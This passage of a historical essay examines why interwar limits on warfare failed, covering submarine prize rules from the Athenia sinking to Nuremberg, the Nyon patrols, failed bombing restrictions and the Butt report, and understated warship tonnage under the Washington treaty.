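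Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, told the naval staff on 3 October that British air patrols made it very hard to follow the prize rules near the British coast. He still expected good results from following them further out, if commanders were careful and their areas well chosen. This private assessment is useful evidence because Dönitz had every reason to call the rules unworkable. They were workable in distant waters but dangerous to follow close to Britain, where the shipping routes converged.

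### What each side had prepared

During naval talks in 1935, Germany offered to keep the submarine rules whether or not other powers did. The minister in charge of the British navy told Parliament that Germany had agreed never to return to unrestricted submarine warfare, meaning attacks on merchant ships without warning. Hansard (1935) records that the Labour politician Aneurin Bevan then asked whether a country on the verge of defeat would keep such a rule if it could win by breaking it. The minister called this "a policy of despair" and said that on such a view nobody could make a treaty with anyone. Germany joined the protocol on 23 November 1936, according to the UK government list, and put its terms into the prize code that it issued to submarine commanders.

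Britain prepared for the possibility that the rules would fail. *Allied and Enemy War Plans and Dispositions*, a chapter of the British official history of the war at sea, describes the plans the Admiralty approved in January 1939. The planners did not know whether German submarines would try to obey the law, but they intended to arm all merchant ships against submarines and aircraft and to train the crews to use the guns. Article 22 did not forbid this.

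A handbook that British captains received in 1938 went further, as Mallison and Mallison show. If the enemy adopted a policy of sinking merchant ships without warning, a merchant captain could fire on a submarine before it attacked or demanded surrender. Later instructions told captains that the enemy had adopted this policy. From then on, a submarine crew that surfaced to stop a British ship lawfully could expect the ship to fire first.

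### The *Athenia*

Britain declared war on 3 September 1939. That afternoon the German naval staff, acting on Hitler's instructions, ordered its Atlantic submarines to attack merchant shipping only under the prize rules. The Office of Naval Intelligence's *War Diary, German Naval Staff, Operations Division, Part A, Volume I* (1948) shows that the order was meant to be temporary. It applied "at present", and a fuller directive of the same day required the navy to prepare a more intense campaign.

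The first breach came within hours of the outbreak of war, when the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* about 200 miles west of the Hebrides. She was carrying about 1,100 passengers, many of them American. U-30's commander, Fritz-Julius Lemp, said he had taken her for a warship. Sanger notes in *Lemp's Fatal Decision* that Lemp had orders not to attack passenger ships, and that Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, was anxious to avoid another *Lusitania*, the liner whose sinking in 1915 had turned world opinion against Germany.

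The naval staff dismissed the news as a British atrocity story because its most northerly submarine should have been at least 70 miles away. It suspected Britain of trying to draw the United States into the war. But early on 5 September it also passed on a new order from Hitler that submarines were not to attack any passenger ship, even one under escort. On 7 September Hitler decided that nobody should try to clear up the incident until the submarines came home. After they returned, Germany hid the truth. Dönitz's war diary left out the sinking, and the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Translation of Extract from the War Diary* (1939) notes that prosecutors later presented the omission as part of a cover-up.

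German orders were at their strictest in the week after the sinking. They protected passenger ships and told submarines not to stop French merchant ships at all. Lemp himself sank two more British ships while carefully following the protocol. But outsiders naturally assumed that Germany had abandoned the rules. A newspaper of 6 September in the Papers Past archive called the sinking "the tearing up of yet another treaty", and three days later the British authorities announced that Germany had begun unrestricted submarine warfare.

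The British could not see those orders. They saw a liner sunk without warning on the first day of the war and a German government that denied responsibility. An admission of error might not have convinced them, but by lying, Germany withheld the one piece of evidence that could have distinguished a commander's mistake from a change of policy.

### Six weeks of exceptions

The German navy then loosened its orders step by step. Most of the dates below come from the two volumes of the naval staff's diary. Mallison and Mallison report the order of 17 October, and Nuremberg Media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021) describes the December order.

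| Date in 1939 | Order to German submarines |
| --- | --- |
| 3 September | Attack merchant ships only under the prize rules |
| 5 September | Spare all passenger ships, even under escort, and do not stop French merchant ships |
| By the end of September | Use force against merchant ships that use their radios; sink troop transports without warning |
| 1 October | Use weapons freely against ships sailing without lights near the British and French coasts |
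| 4 October | Do the same to enemy merchant ships known to be armed; the area for unlit ships extends further into the Atlantic |
| 17 October | Attack all enemy merchant ships without warning |
| December | Do not rescue crews or passengers |

The navy's reasons for these exceptions were often weak. It justified attacks on unlit ships by saying they must be assumed to be warships, yet a month earlier it had told German merchant ships to sail without lights at night. When it enlarged the area on 4 October, it had to tell German ships returning from overseas to go around it, presumably so that its submarines would not sink them.

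The German naval staff's reasoning about armed ships was worse. It admitted that a submarine could make out a merchant ship's guns "only with great difficulty, in most cases not at all". It regarded the order on armed ships as a stopgap until political conditions allowed it to sink every enemy merchant ship without warning. According to the same diary, the Admiralty broadcast a call on the evening of 1 October for British ships to ram German submarines, which the staff described as a "welcome pretext" for intensifying the campaign.

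British guns therefore probably did not force Germany to abandon the rules, though they did make compliance more dangerous, and Germany could not sustain many losses. Dönitz had 29 submarines for the Atlantic and expected to lose at least two a month. But the navy had been preparing to go beyond the rules since the first day of the war and held back mainly for political reasons. On 7 September Raeder told Hitler that France seemed reluctant to fight, and that France and perhaps Britain might accept the situation in the east once Poland collapsed. Germany also worried about the United States. On 1 October the navy limited the first area in which submarines could attack unlit ships so that an American steamer, the *Iroquois*, could leave Ireland undisturbed.

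By then Poland had fallen and Britain had not made peace. On 2 October Raeder said that a siege by submarines and aircraft would be the most effective way to defeat Britain. On 4 October, the day of the order on armed ships, the staff noted that a speech by Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, offered little hope of a change in British policy. Bevan had asked what a country would do on the verge of defeat. Germany was far from defeat, having just won a campaign, but it dropped the rules because they were an obstacle to defeating Britain.

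Germany later declared much of the North Atlantic an operational zone and accepted no responsibility for what happened to ships inside it. This put neutral ships at risk as well as enemy ones.

### The American order

In 1922 an American advisory committee said that the United States would never want its navy to wage unlimited submarine warfare, and that public opinion would bring down any administration that tried it. On 7 December 1941, at 5:52 p.m. in Washington, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the American navy, ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the American submariner Joel Ira Holwitt, calls the order a reversal of America's long defence of freedom of the seas.

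Stark sent the order only hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, but Holwitt argues that it was not an angry response to the attack. StrategyPage's *Book Review* finds his case convincing. American planners had been preparing for a war with Japan since 1906, and they increasingly expected a long naval war of attrition. The idea predated the attack, which determined only when Stark sent the order.

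The American case is in some ways more damaging to the rules than the German one. Germany followed them for a few weeks before inventing exceptions, but the United States did not try to follow them, or wait to see how Japanese submarines would treat American merchant ships. It also kept the order secret, so neutral ships had no warning. The lack of warning mattered less than it might have because, as Mallison and Mallison point out, there was little neutral shipping in the Pacific apart from Soviet vessels in the north.

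The Mallisons do not think the United States broke the protocol. In their view, merchant ships on both sides had become part of the war effort, so they were no longer merchant ships in the sense the drafters intended. Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States all acted on this reading. The Mallisons argue that under any other reading, the rule would have no practical effect, because no navy would follow it.

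Their argument has some support in the drafters' report of 1930, but it defends Article 22 by narrowing it severely. In a long war nearly every enemy cargo ship carries something useful to its government. If that makes a ship a target, the article protected hardly anyone on the ships that submarines were most likely to attack. The legal scholar Robert Tucker, whom the Mallisons criticise, read "merchant vessel" more literally and concluded that neither side in the Pacific had tried to obey the protocol.

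### What the Nuremberg tribunal decided

After the war, the Allies tried Dönitz and other German leaders at Nuremberg. Dönitz had commanded the submarines and then the whole navy, and one of the charges against him was that he had waged unrestricted submarine warfare, contrary to the protocol.

The tribunal did not find Dönitz guilty for his campaign against British armed merchant ships, but it ruled that his order to sink neutral ships without warning inside operational zones violated the protocol. It ruled this way because the governments that wrote the rules knew Germany had used such zones in the First World War and still made no exception for them.

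The Mallisons reply that silence about zones might equally mean that they were lawful. That seems weak, since Article 22 named two exceptions and entering a zone was not one of them. Their point about neutral ships is better, since many sailed in Allied convoys, where a submarine commander could not tell them from British ships. From the summer of 1940 Britain also refused port facilities to ships without a British warrant, which pushed neutral owners into trades that Britain considered essential. But a transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project records Dönitz's lawyer telling the court that Swedish, Swiss and Turkish ships had been able to cross the German zone along agreed routes. Germany could evidently spare neutral ships when it had an arrangement for recognising them.

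The prosecution also accused Dönitz over an order of September 1942. A German submarine, U-156, had sunk the troopship *Laconia* and then found that 1,800 Italian prisoners of war were aboard. Its captain, Werner Hartenstein, radioed an uncoded appeal for help and promised not to attack rescuers who did not attack him. Dönitz sent other submarines to assist. Four days after the sinking, an American bomber attacked U-156 while it was towing lifeboats and showing a red cross flag. The next day Dönitz forbade his submarines to try to rescue survivors or to give food or water to people in lifeboats. The tribunal did not convict him on this charge, but it said the order's ambiguity deserved the strongest censure.

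Allied practice had more effect on Doenitz's sentence than on the verdict. His lawyer had sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes the lawyer as saying he wanted to show that the American navy had interpreted the rules "in exactly the same way" as the German navy. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare. The judges also had a British order of 8 May 1940 to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway. BooksRun's *Doenitz at Nuremberg, a reappraisal* quotes their conclusion that his sentence was "not assessed on the ground of his breaches" of submarine law.

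The Nuremberg tribunal sentenced Dönitz to ten years for other crimes. It upheld the submarine rules as law but did not punish him for breaking them, because Britain and the United States, two of the countries judging him, had done much the same thing.

### Nyon

Two years before the war, however, other governments had enforced the same rules with some success. In the summer of 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, unidentified submarines were attacking merchant ships in the Mediterranean. In August attackers near the Dardanelles sank two ships carrying Soviet supplies to the Spanish Republic. Both sides in Spain denied responsibility. Most of the submarines belonged to Italy, which supported General Franco's rebels and had signed the submarine protocol less than a year earlier.

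Nine governments, not including Italy, met at Nyon, in Switzerland, on 9 September and had an agreement by 14 September. They told their navies to counter-attack and, if possible, destroy any submarine that broke the 1930 rules by attacking a ship belonging to neither side in the Spanish conflict. Navies were to do the same to a submarine found near a recent attack if the circumstances gave good grounds for believing it had carried out the attack. The text reproduced by lagen.nu gave most of the patrolling to the British and French fleets, which divided the high seas between them, while other parties guarded their own waters. Merchant ships could follow recommended routes, where they were easier to protect. Because the parties had restricted their own submarines, a patrol that found one had less reason to hesitate.

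The agreement needed many ships. A report in Papers Past put the British share at about 35 destroyers, more than the usual strength in the Mediterranean, with aircraft to help them search. It quoted *The Times*'s naval writer, who thought the patrols could not protect every ship but would make attacks "highly dangerous" for submarines that had so far run little risk. Three days after the first agreement, the same nine governments extended it to attacks by surface ships and aircraft.

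After the Nyon conference, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, said in a broadcast reported in the Hokitika Guardian's *Piracy Patrol* (1937), "We believe we have stopped submarine piracy in the Mediterranean." He was largely right, as the submarine attacks almost stopped. On 30 September Italy, the main suspect, officially joined the effort against piracy by signing a supplementary agreement with Britain and France, listed in BAILII's *Agreement Piracy in the Mediterranean (Supplementary to the Nyon Arrangement)* (1937).

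The attacks stopped too soon for the patrols to have worn down the Italian submarine force. More likely, the threat of losing submarines and being caught was enough to stop them. Italy was not openly at war with the countries whose ships it was sinking, and it needed to be able to deny the attacks. A wrecked Italian submarine would have made denial very difficult.

The rules were much easier to enforce in 1937 than in 1939. The Tablet's *The World Week by Week* (1937) remarked that the incidents had "not in fact been very numerous", although they had made shipping feel unsafe. The British and French navies were at peace and could concentrate on one sea. Two years later Britain had an average of 2,500 merchant ships at sea on any day, spread across the world, and the Admiralty did not have enough cruisers to escort them all in ocean convoys. The threat of destruction had also stopped being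 a reason to obey the rules. In 1937 a submarine could avoid being sunk by leaving merchant ships alone, but in 1939 Germany was already at war with Britain and France, whose navies would try to sink its submarines whether or not they obeyed.

The Nyon agreement of 1937 showed that navies could enforce the submarine rules in peacetime against secret attacks by a government that had signed them, at least when the attacks were not vital to that government's survival and stronger navies were willing to use force. But the Italian submarines gave up the attacks rather than begin stopping ships, checking papers and putting crews in safety. Nyon therefore did not test whether a submarine could obey the rules and still do much damage to an enemy's trade.

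## Why did no limit on bombing cities last?

The submarine rules were law when war began, but no treaty on bombing was in force, although governments had been trying to write one since 1922. In September 1939 the people of Europe's cities depended on promises to limit bombing that Britain, France and Germany had made to President Roosevelt on the first day of the fighting. Each government said it would keep its promise only if the enemy did the same. Bombers were so inaccurate, especially at night, that a government could seldom tell whether the enemy had broken its promise or missed its target.

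### The air rules of 1923

The Hague air rules are the second part of the Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), which also contains a code for wartime radio. Article 22 forbade bombing intended to terrorise civilians, and Article 24 was an attempt to define what aircraft could bomb.

Older law had protected "undefended" towns, a test that meant little once aircraft could fly over the defences. Article 24 instead allowed attacks only on military objectives, which it defined as things whose total or partial destruction would give the attacker "an obvious military advantage". It then limited lawful targets to military forces, works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines used for military purposes.

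The article allowed more risk to civilians near the fighting than far from it. Far from the land battle, an aircraft had to "abstain from bombing" if it could not attack a lawful target without bombing civilians indiscriminately. An arms factory in a crowded district could therefore be a military objective that aircraft were not allowed to bomb. Close to the battle, a commander could bombard the town itself if he could reasonably presume that enough troops were concentrated there to justify the danger to civilians. A state that broke these rules owed compensation.

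The American delegation had wanted a plain list of what airmen could and could not bomb. It complained that "military objective", a British phrase, left too much to the individual commander. The final text used both the phrase and a list, but the list left out targets such as power stations and the homes of arms workers. The rules provided inspectors only for historic monuments, not for cities as a whole. A state could protect a monument and up to 500 metres around it from bombing if three neutral representatives checked that its army was not using the area.

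The major powers thought the rules unrealistic, and none adopted them, probably in large part because of the duty to abstain. Most of the factories worth bombing in a European war were in towns, so a country with a strong bomber force would have given up many of its best targets. A weaker country had no particular reason to believe that the stronger one would keep its word. Still, nobody produced anything better, and an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1934) described the rules as the best thinking yet put into a form that might become a convention.

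### The Geneva proposals

Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden to have an air force, was the keenest advocate of a ban on bombing. Only Russia, China, the Netherlands and Sweden supported its 1929 proposal for a ban, according to the newspaper report *Prohibition of Aerial Bombing in War* (1929). At the disarmament conference in May 1932, Germany tried to have all military aviation classed as offensive and therefore abolished or put under international control. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reported that the conference's Air Commission rejected this by 22 votes to seven.

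In a resolution of 23 July 1932, the conference then absolutely prohibited air attacks on civilians. It also promised to abolish all bombing between the parties if they could agree on how to make the ban effective. In *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, the Spanish delegate Madariaga (1932) argued that the prohibition on attacking civilians would remain "purely theoretical" unless states either gave up bombing altogether or confined it to military objectives. He wanted to settle the total ban first. Under a total ban, nobody would have to judge whether a bomb that hit a city street had been meant for the railway station.

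The conference could not agree on how to make a total ban effective, mainly because of airliners. In the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), the French delegation had pointed out that April that a civil aircraft became a military one as soon as it was fitted with weapons. If every country scrapped its bombers, the country with the largest airline might have the strongest bomber force. France proposed that only international bodies should own large transport aircraft, and that the League should be free to requisition them at any time. The delegation claimed that all the difficulties "can easily be surmounted", which was optimistic because France was asking governments to give up their national airlines.

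Britain offered a full text on 16 March 1933. Article 34 of the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933) would have banned the parties from bombing from the air, except for "police purposes" in some remote areas. The proposal was serious in some ways. The ban had no expiry date, and a government at war could suspend most of the convention but not this article. The largest air forces would shrink to 500 aircraft each. League representatives could inspect civil aircraft for features that would help to convert them for war, and governments would have to ground any that the inspectors objected to. But the draft did not define "police purposes" or name the areas. It also expressly allowed the victim of a gas attack to retaliate with gas, but had no rule on how the victim of a bombing raid could respond.

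Britain wanted the exception because it used aircraft to control tribes in the Middle East and on India's North-West Frontier. The Evening Post's *Bombs from Air* (1933) reported a "storm" when the conference debated the exception in May. One delegate sarcastically asked why only remote regions should enjoy the fruits of civilisation. The American delegate, Wilson, said that the ban's force would come from a growing belief that bombing was a crime, which any exception would weaken. Anthony Eden, speaking for Britain, replied that bombing reduced casualties by making it unnecessary to send troops, and that a warning was usually enough. He offered to name the regions Britain meant.

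The article banning bombing passed its first reading despite the police exception, so the exception does not seem to explain why the ban failed. The problem of civil aircraft was still unresolved when Germany left the conference in October 1933. According to Hansard (1936), the Air Commission had last met on 17 March 1933, the day after Britain submitted its draft, and three years later the British air minister still saw no prospect of progress on supervising civil aviation.

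The exception for bombing on the frontiers gave other governments a reason to doubt British motives. Lord Londonderry, who had been air minister during the conference, told the House of Lords that he had had "the utmost difficulty" in keeping the bomber even for that use. In the same speech, recorded in Hansard (1935), he called the bomber the weapon to which the air force "owes its separate existence", so his ministry had more at stake than a cheap way of policing tribes. In 1938 the Nazi newspaper *Der Angriff* accused Britain of hypocrisy for condemning air raids in Spain and China while bombing villages in India. The Spectator (1938) called the comparison grossly unfair because British airmen gave 48 hours' warning, but conceded that Germans would be hard to convince.

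### Principles and promises

By June 1938, German and Italian aircraft had bombed Guernica, in Spain, and Japanese aircraft were bombing crowded Chinese cities. That month Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told Parliament that the existing laws of war did not entirely fit air warfare, but that three of their principles applied to it. Airminded's *Debating bombing and foreign intervention* quotes them: attackers must not deliberately target civilians, must aim only at identifiable military targets, and must take reasonable care to spare anyone living nearby.

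The League adopted these in a resolution that September. They were looser than the 1923 rules because they did not define a military objective and asked airmen only to avoid negligence, whereas Article 24 had in some cases forbidden bombing altogether. The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* said the proposals had "little more than a melancholy academic interest" and would be worth something only if they were practicable and governments generally trusted each other to observe them.

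Spain showed how hard it would be to establish that an attacker had broken a limit on bombing. The newspaper report *Unsatisfactory* summarised a resolution that the League Council adopted in January 1939 on the British committee's findings about raids on the Republican side. In some cases, the attackers had hit civilians "either intentionally or negligently". The Council did not say which, though a government deciding whether to retaliate would need to know.

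On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt (1939) sent the same message to London, Paris, Rome, Berlin and Warsaw. He asked each government to declare publicly that it would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilians or unfortified cities from the air, but only on condition that its opponents observed the same rule.

Britain, France and Germany replied quickly to Roosevelt's request. Britain said it had already decided to bomb only "strictly military objectives", as long as its opponents did too (British Embassy, Washington, 1939). France gave the same assurance but reserved the right to do whatever it considered appropriate if the enemy did not comply, according to the text the American ambassador telegraphed home (Bullitt, 1939). Hitler endorsed the request "unconditionally", then added that it was "a self-evident prerequisite" for his orders that enemy air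 forces kept to the same rule (Hansard, 1939).

Roosevelt had asked governments not to bomb cities, but they promised only to limit their bombing to military objectives. Every large city contained stations, barracks and factories, so a government could bomb a city and still claim to be keeping its word. Nobody said whether one stray bomb would release the other side from its promise, or who would decide. When Lord Strabolgi asked in Parliament whether Hitler's promise covered Poland as well as Britain, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could say only that he saw no limitation in the wording.

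### From Warsaw to London

German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1943). The minister dated Hitler's reply to 3 September, but it mentions "my Reichstag speech of to-day", which Hitler gave on the 1st. Hitler therefore made his promise on the day his air force began bombing Warsaw.

In mid-September Hitler's headquarters announced that German forces would bombard open towns in Poland. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) called this Germany's "delayed but definitive answer" to the American appeal. On 18 September Roosevelt said in *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians* that he was deeply shocked and hoped the warring governments would renew their orders against bombing civilians. A week later hundreds of German aircraft attacked Warsaw in the heaviest raid of the campaign. The raid showed that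 the French fear of converted airliners had been reasonable. It included Junkers 52 transports, a type that airlines also flew, whose crews shovelled incendiary bombs out of the doors.

Germany could argue that Warsaw was a defended city under siege, where even the 1923 rules would have applied a looser test. But that test still required the attacker to weigh the danger to civilians, and a deliberate raid that scattered incendiaries over a city of more than a million people is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

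Britain and France did not retaliate. In Parliament, Strabolgi had said that he would regard an illegal attack on an ally as an attack on Britain, but the British government did not act on this view. For the next eight months British bombers mostly dropped leaflets over Germany and attacked warships at sea. They had orders not to attack ships in dock if the bombs might hit civilians ashore. Germany was similarly careful over Britain.

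The fighting in western Europe, which began on 10 May 1940, quickly ended this restraint. That day German bombers looking for a French airfield got lost and bombed the German city of Freiburg. They killed 57 people, and the German government blamed the enemy.

Four days later German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 850 people. The German army had planned the raid to break Dutch resistance and had threatened to destroy the city unless it surrendered, but the bombing went ahead partly by mistake. Negotiations were under way when the bombers arrived, and the ground troops fired red flares to turn them back. Some crews saw the flares and left, but more than half of the aircraft dropped their bombs. Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. People in London and Paris knew nothing of the flares and took the raid as a sign of what Germany intended to do elsewhere.

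On 15 May the British War Cabinet allowed its bombers to attack Germany east of the Rhine, and that night about a hundred of them set out for oil plants and railways, mainly in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Ministers had been discussing the decision for days, mostly because the battle in France was going badly and they hoped to disrupt the German advance. The bombing of Rotterdam made it easier to defend. Over the summer, the British added aircraft factories, docks and more of the railway system to their target lists. Official policy still forbade indiscriminate bombing, but commanders gave crews more freedom to attack something else if they could not find their target.

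On the night of 24 August, German crews dropped bombs on central London. They had probably lost their way while looking for oil tanks and an aircraft factory further down the Thames. Hitler had reserved any decision to attack London for himself and had not ordered this attack. The next night, Churchill sent bombers to attack military and industrial targets in Berlin, but cloud covered the city, and the bombs fell over a wide area and had little effect. British bombers returned several times over the following days. On 4 September Hitler publicly promised to wipe out British cities, and on 7 September his air force began the Blitz, a campaign against London and other cities that had killed more than 40,000 civilians by the following May.

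German crews bombed London by mistake in August 1940, but Britain chose to raid Berlin within a day, and Germany later chose to begin the Blitz. More time might not have helped Britain recognise the mistake. Bombs had already fallen on London's suburbs that month, and a crater in the City looked the same whether or not the crew knew where they were. At Bari in 1943, by contrast, the Allies had time to discover that the mustard gas came from their own ship, and gas in a harbour was so unusual that somebody had to explain it.

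### What a night bomber could hit

British bombers had been flying mainly at night since December 1939, when German fighters shot down 12 of 22 on a daylight mission. Their crews reported finding and hitting their targets. In the summer of 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, an economist working for Churchill's scientific adviser, compared those reports with about 650 photographs taken from bombers on 100 raids in June and July. The blog Combined Bomber Offensive (2015) and War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describe his findings, known as the Butt report.

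| British bombers, June and July 1941 | Share that came within five miles of the target |
| --- | --- |
| All aircraft sent out | 1 in 5 |
| Aircraft recorded as attacking the target | 1 in 3 |
| – over French ports | 2 in 3 |
| – over Germany | 1 in 4 |
| – over the Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| – at full moon | 2 in 5 |
| – at new moon | 1 in 15 |

The Butt report counted a crew as accurate if it bombed within five miles of its target. A circle with that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, which is larger than most cities, so an "accurate" crew could still miss the town that contained its target.

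Churchill found it "an awful thought" that three-quarters of the bombs might be going astray. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, objected that the weather had been poor in those months and that the photographs covered only a tenth of the sorties. Both points were fair, but later evidence supported Butt. A postwar study found that 49 per cent of the bombs British aircraft dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country. According to the official Canadian history, photographs from attacks on Cologne, Essen and other cities in April 1942 still rarely showed the target.

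The figures suggest that the promises of 1939 meant little in practice. Britain had said it would bomb only military objectives, and for two years most of its airmen believed they were doing so. The people being bombed had good reason to think otherwise. Article 24 of the unadopted 1923 rules would have required a force to stop if it could not hit a factory without bombing everything around it. Few governments would have accepted that during a war, and Britain least of all after the fall of France, when bombing was almost its only means of attacking Germany.

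### Accident or design?

One well-supported reading of 1940 is that restraint was real and failed through mistakes and retaliation. For the first eight months of the war, Britain and Germany could have bombed each other's cities, but neither did. Britain held back even after Germany bombed Warsaw. Hitler kept London off the target list well into August, and the crews who bombed it that month had no orders to do so. If they had found the oil tanks they were sent to bomb, the Blitz might at least have begun later.

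But the order of events counts against this explanation. The British Cabinet chose to bomb German industry in May 1940, three months before bombs fell on central London. In July, Churchill wrote to his minister of aircraft production that the one sure way to defeat Hitler was an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" on Germany by heavy bombers. Germany attacked London in September for its own reasons, to draw British fighters into battle and prepare for an invasion. Both sides had also given up little by holding back earlier, because Britain's small bomber force needed time to grow and Germany needed its bombers to support its army.

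The other reading is that air forces built to bomb cities would have done so sooner or later. This fits Britain fairly well, since its air force had used the bomber to justify its independence, as Londonderry said, and in 1936 had begun designing large bombers meant mainly to attack a distant country's industry. Germany is a weaker example, because it had built its air force largely to help its army, yet it bombed Warsaw eight months before Britain bombed any German city. Equipment alone therefore did not decide whether cities were bombed. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro gives more weight to military culture, meaning what each service believed about how to win wars.

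The second reading seems to better explain why the limit failed, while the first helps explain when. The German mistake in August probably brought forward a campaign against cities that both governments already had reasons to want. Britain's later decisions depended even less on accident. In December 1940, after a German raid had devastated Coventry, Britain ordered its bombers to aim at the centre of Mannheim. In February 1942, six months after the Butt report, it told them to concentrate on attacking the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. By then, retaliation had weakened the objections to bombing cities. British commanders also knew that their crews could not reliably hit anything smaller than a town, and they were unwilling to stop bombing.

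Breaches of a total ban on bombing, like the one proposed at Geneva, would have been easier to identify than breaches of a rule about military objectives, but the ban would probably have failed sooner. Most generals could imagine fighting without gas, but by 1939 they were counting on aircraft to bomb bridges, airfields and columns of troops from the first day of the war.

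## Were limits on the weapons themselves easier to check and harder to abandon?

Promises to limit how bombers were used let every air force keep its bombers. Governments could instead restrict the weapons themselves, and between the wars they did this most thoroughly with warships. A government that abandoned the ship limits needed years to build beyond them, which gave rivals plenty of warning. Compliance was harder to check than one might expect, because a government could build a ship of roughly the permitted size and lie about its weight.

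### Tons and inches

The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty on battleships on 6 February 1922, the same day as the treaty on submarines and gas. Unlike that treaty, it came into force. The British Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) lists the 70 battleships and battlecruisers that the five powers could keep. A new battleship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Other warships, except aircraft carriers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 8 inches, and these limits soon became the standard for heavy cruisers.

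The limits led Britain to cancel four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each that it had ordered in 1921. Rivals could also watch the disposal of old ships fairly easily. Within six months, the owner of a ship on the scrap list had to remove its guns, its ammunition and either its side armour or its engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.

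Weight was harder to define, because a ship's displacement (the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals its own weight) changes by thousands of tons as it takes on fuel and burns it. The treaty therefore introduced "standard displacement", the weight of the ship fully manned and ready for sea, with all its ammunition, food and stores, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". (Feed water is the supply for the boilers.) Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, describes this as a compromise. American ships had to cross the Pacific, and if their fuel had counted, they would have had much less weight left for guns and armour than Italian ships built for the Mediterranean. The blog adds that no ship was ever in the condition the treaty described.

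Cheating on displacement was hard to see. Each power had to tell the others a new ship's standard displacement, length, width and draught, meaning how deep it sat in the water. If the figures were true, anyone could estimate the ship's weight by multiplying the three dimensions and allowing for the curve of the hull. But on a hull the size of the German battleship *Bismarck*, an extra 6,000 tons added only about a metre to the draught. The *Bismarck* could carry more than 7,000 tons of fuel oil, so an observer who thought it was sitting too low could not tell whether the cause was illegal armour or full fuel tanks.

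No agency checked the figures. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of the interwar agreements, found no sign that the naval negotiators had considered creating one. Governments seem to have relied on their naval attachés, the embassy officers who reported on foreign fleets. The attachés rarely complained of lacking information, except about the Pacific islands that Japan governed, which no foreign naval observer could visit.

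### What the ships really weighed

The five ships below all weighed more than their governments declared. The figures are standard displacement, and those for actual weight are rounded.

| Ship | Country and year of completion | Declared tons | Actual tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Lexington*, aircraft carrier | United States, 1927 | 33,000 | 36,000 |
| *Gorizia*, heavy cruiser | Italy, 1931 | 10,000 | 11,700 |
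| *Mogami*, light cruiser | Japan, 1935 | 8,500 | 11,000 |
| *Littorio*, battleship | Italy, 1940 | 35,000 | 40,700 |
| *Bismarck*, battleship | Germany, 1940 | 35,000 | 41,000 |

The *Lexington* was the mildest case. The treaty allowed each power two carriers of up to 33,000 tons. A separate clause let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships to protect them against air and submarine attack. The American navy was building the *Lexington* out of an unfinished battlecruiser and decided that this clause covered the new carrier too. This was a generous reading of a clause about refitting old ships, but the navy was open about it. It listed the ship at 33,000 tons, with a footnote saying that the figure left out the allowance.

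Japan had a different reason to understate the *Mogami*'s tonnage. The London treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of Japan's light cruisers, so reporting a lower figure for each ship left room for more. Naval Gazing considers the *Mogami* class probably the worst violator of the tonnage limits.

Battleship designers struggled from the start to fit the ships they wanted within the Washington treaty's 35,000-ton limit. *Battleships Littorio or Vittorio Veneto Class* describes an Italian design of 1928 for a ship of that weight with 16-inch guns and armour to match. The *Littorio*, as Italy eventually built it, carried 15-inch guns and was still more than 5,000 tons over the limit. Germany had not signed the treaty, but it accepted the same limit in a 1937 agreement with Britain while it was building the *Bismarck*, which also exceeded it. By contrast, the first American heavy cruisers came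 out about 900 tons under the limit for cruisers because their designers had been so anxious not to exceed it.

Governments also found lawful ways round the limits. The London treaty exempted warships under 600 tons, so Japan built torpedo boats just below that weight and loaded them with so many weapons that one capsized in a storm in 1934. The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed in 1919, limited Germany's largest ships to 10,000 tons but, according to *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 2023), did not limit the size of their guns. Germany put 11-inch guns on ships the size of a cruiser. These "pocket battleships" outgunned every cruiser the Washington powers could build and could outrun most battleships. By 1936 negotiators were defining classes of ship much more closely. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) allows a "minor war vessel" no torpedoes and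 a designed speed of no more than twenty knots.

Britain learned by luck that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was overweight. In August 1936, while the ship was off Spain, aviation fuel exploded on board and blew out part of the bow, and the captain had to put in for repairs at Gibraltar, a British base. According to the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, the dockyard workers and naval staff there could easily see that the cruiser was far too heavy and had more armour than Italy admitted. They reported this to London, but Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, never raised it with Rome. Britain was trying to repair its relations with Italy after the war in Ethiopia, and a quarrel over the cruiser's extra 1,700 tons would have made that harder.

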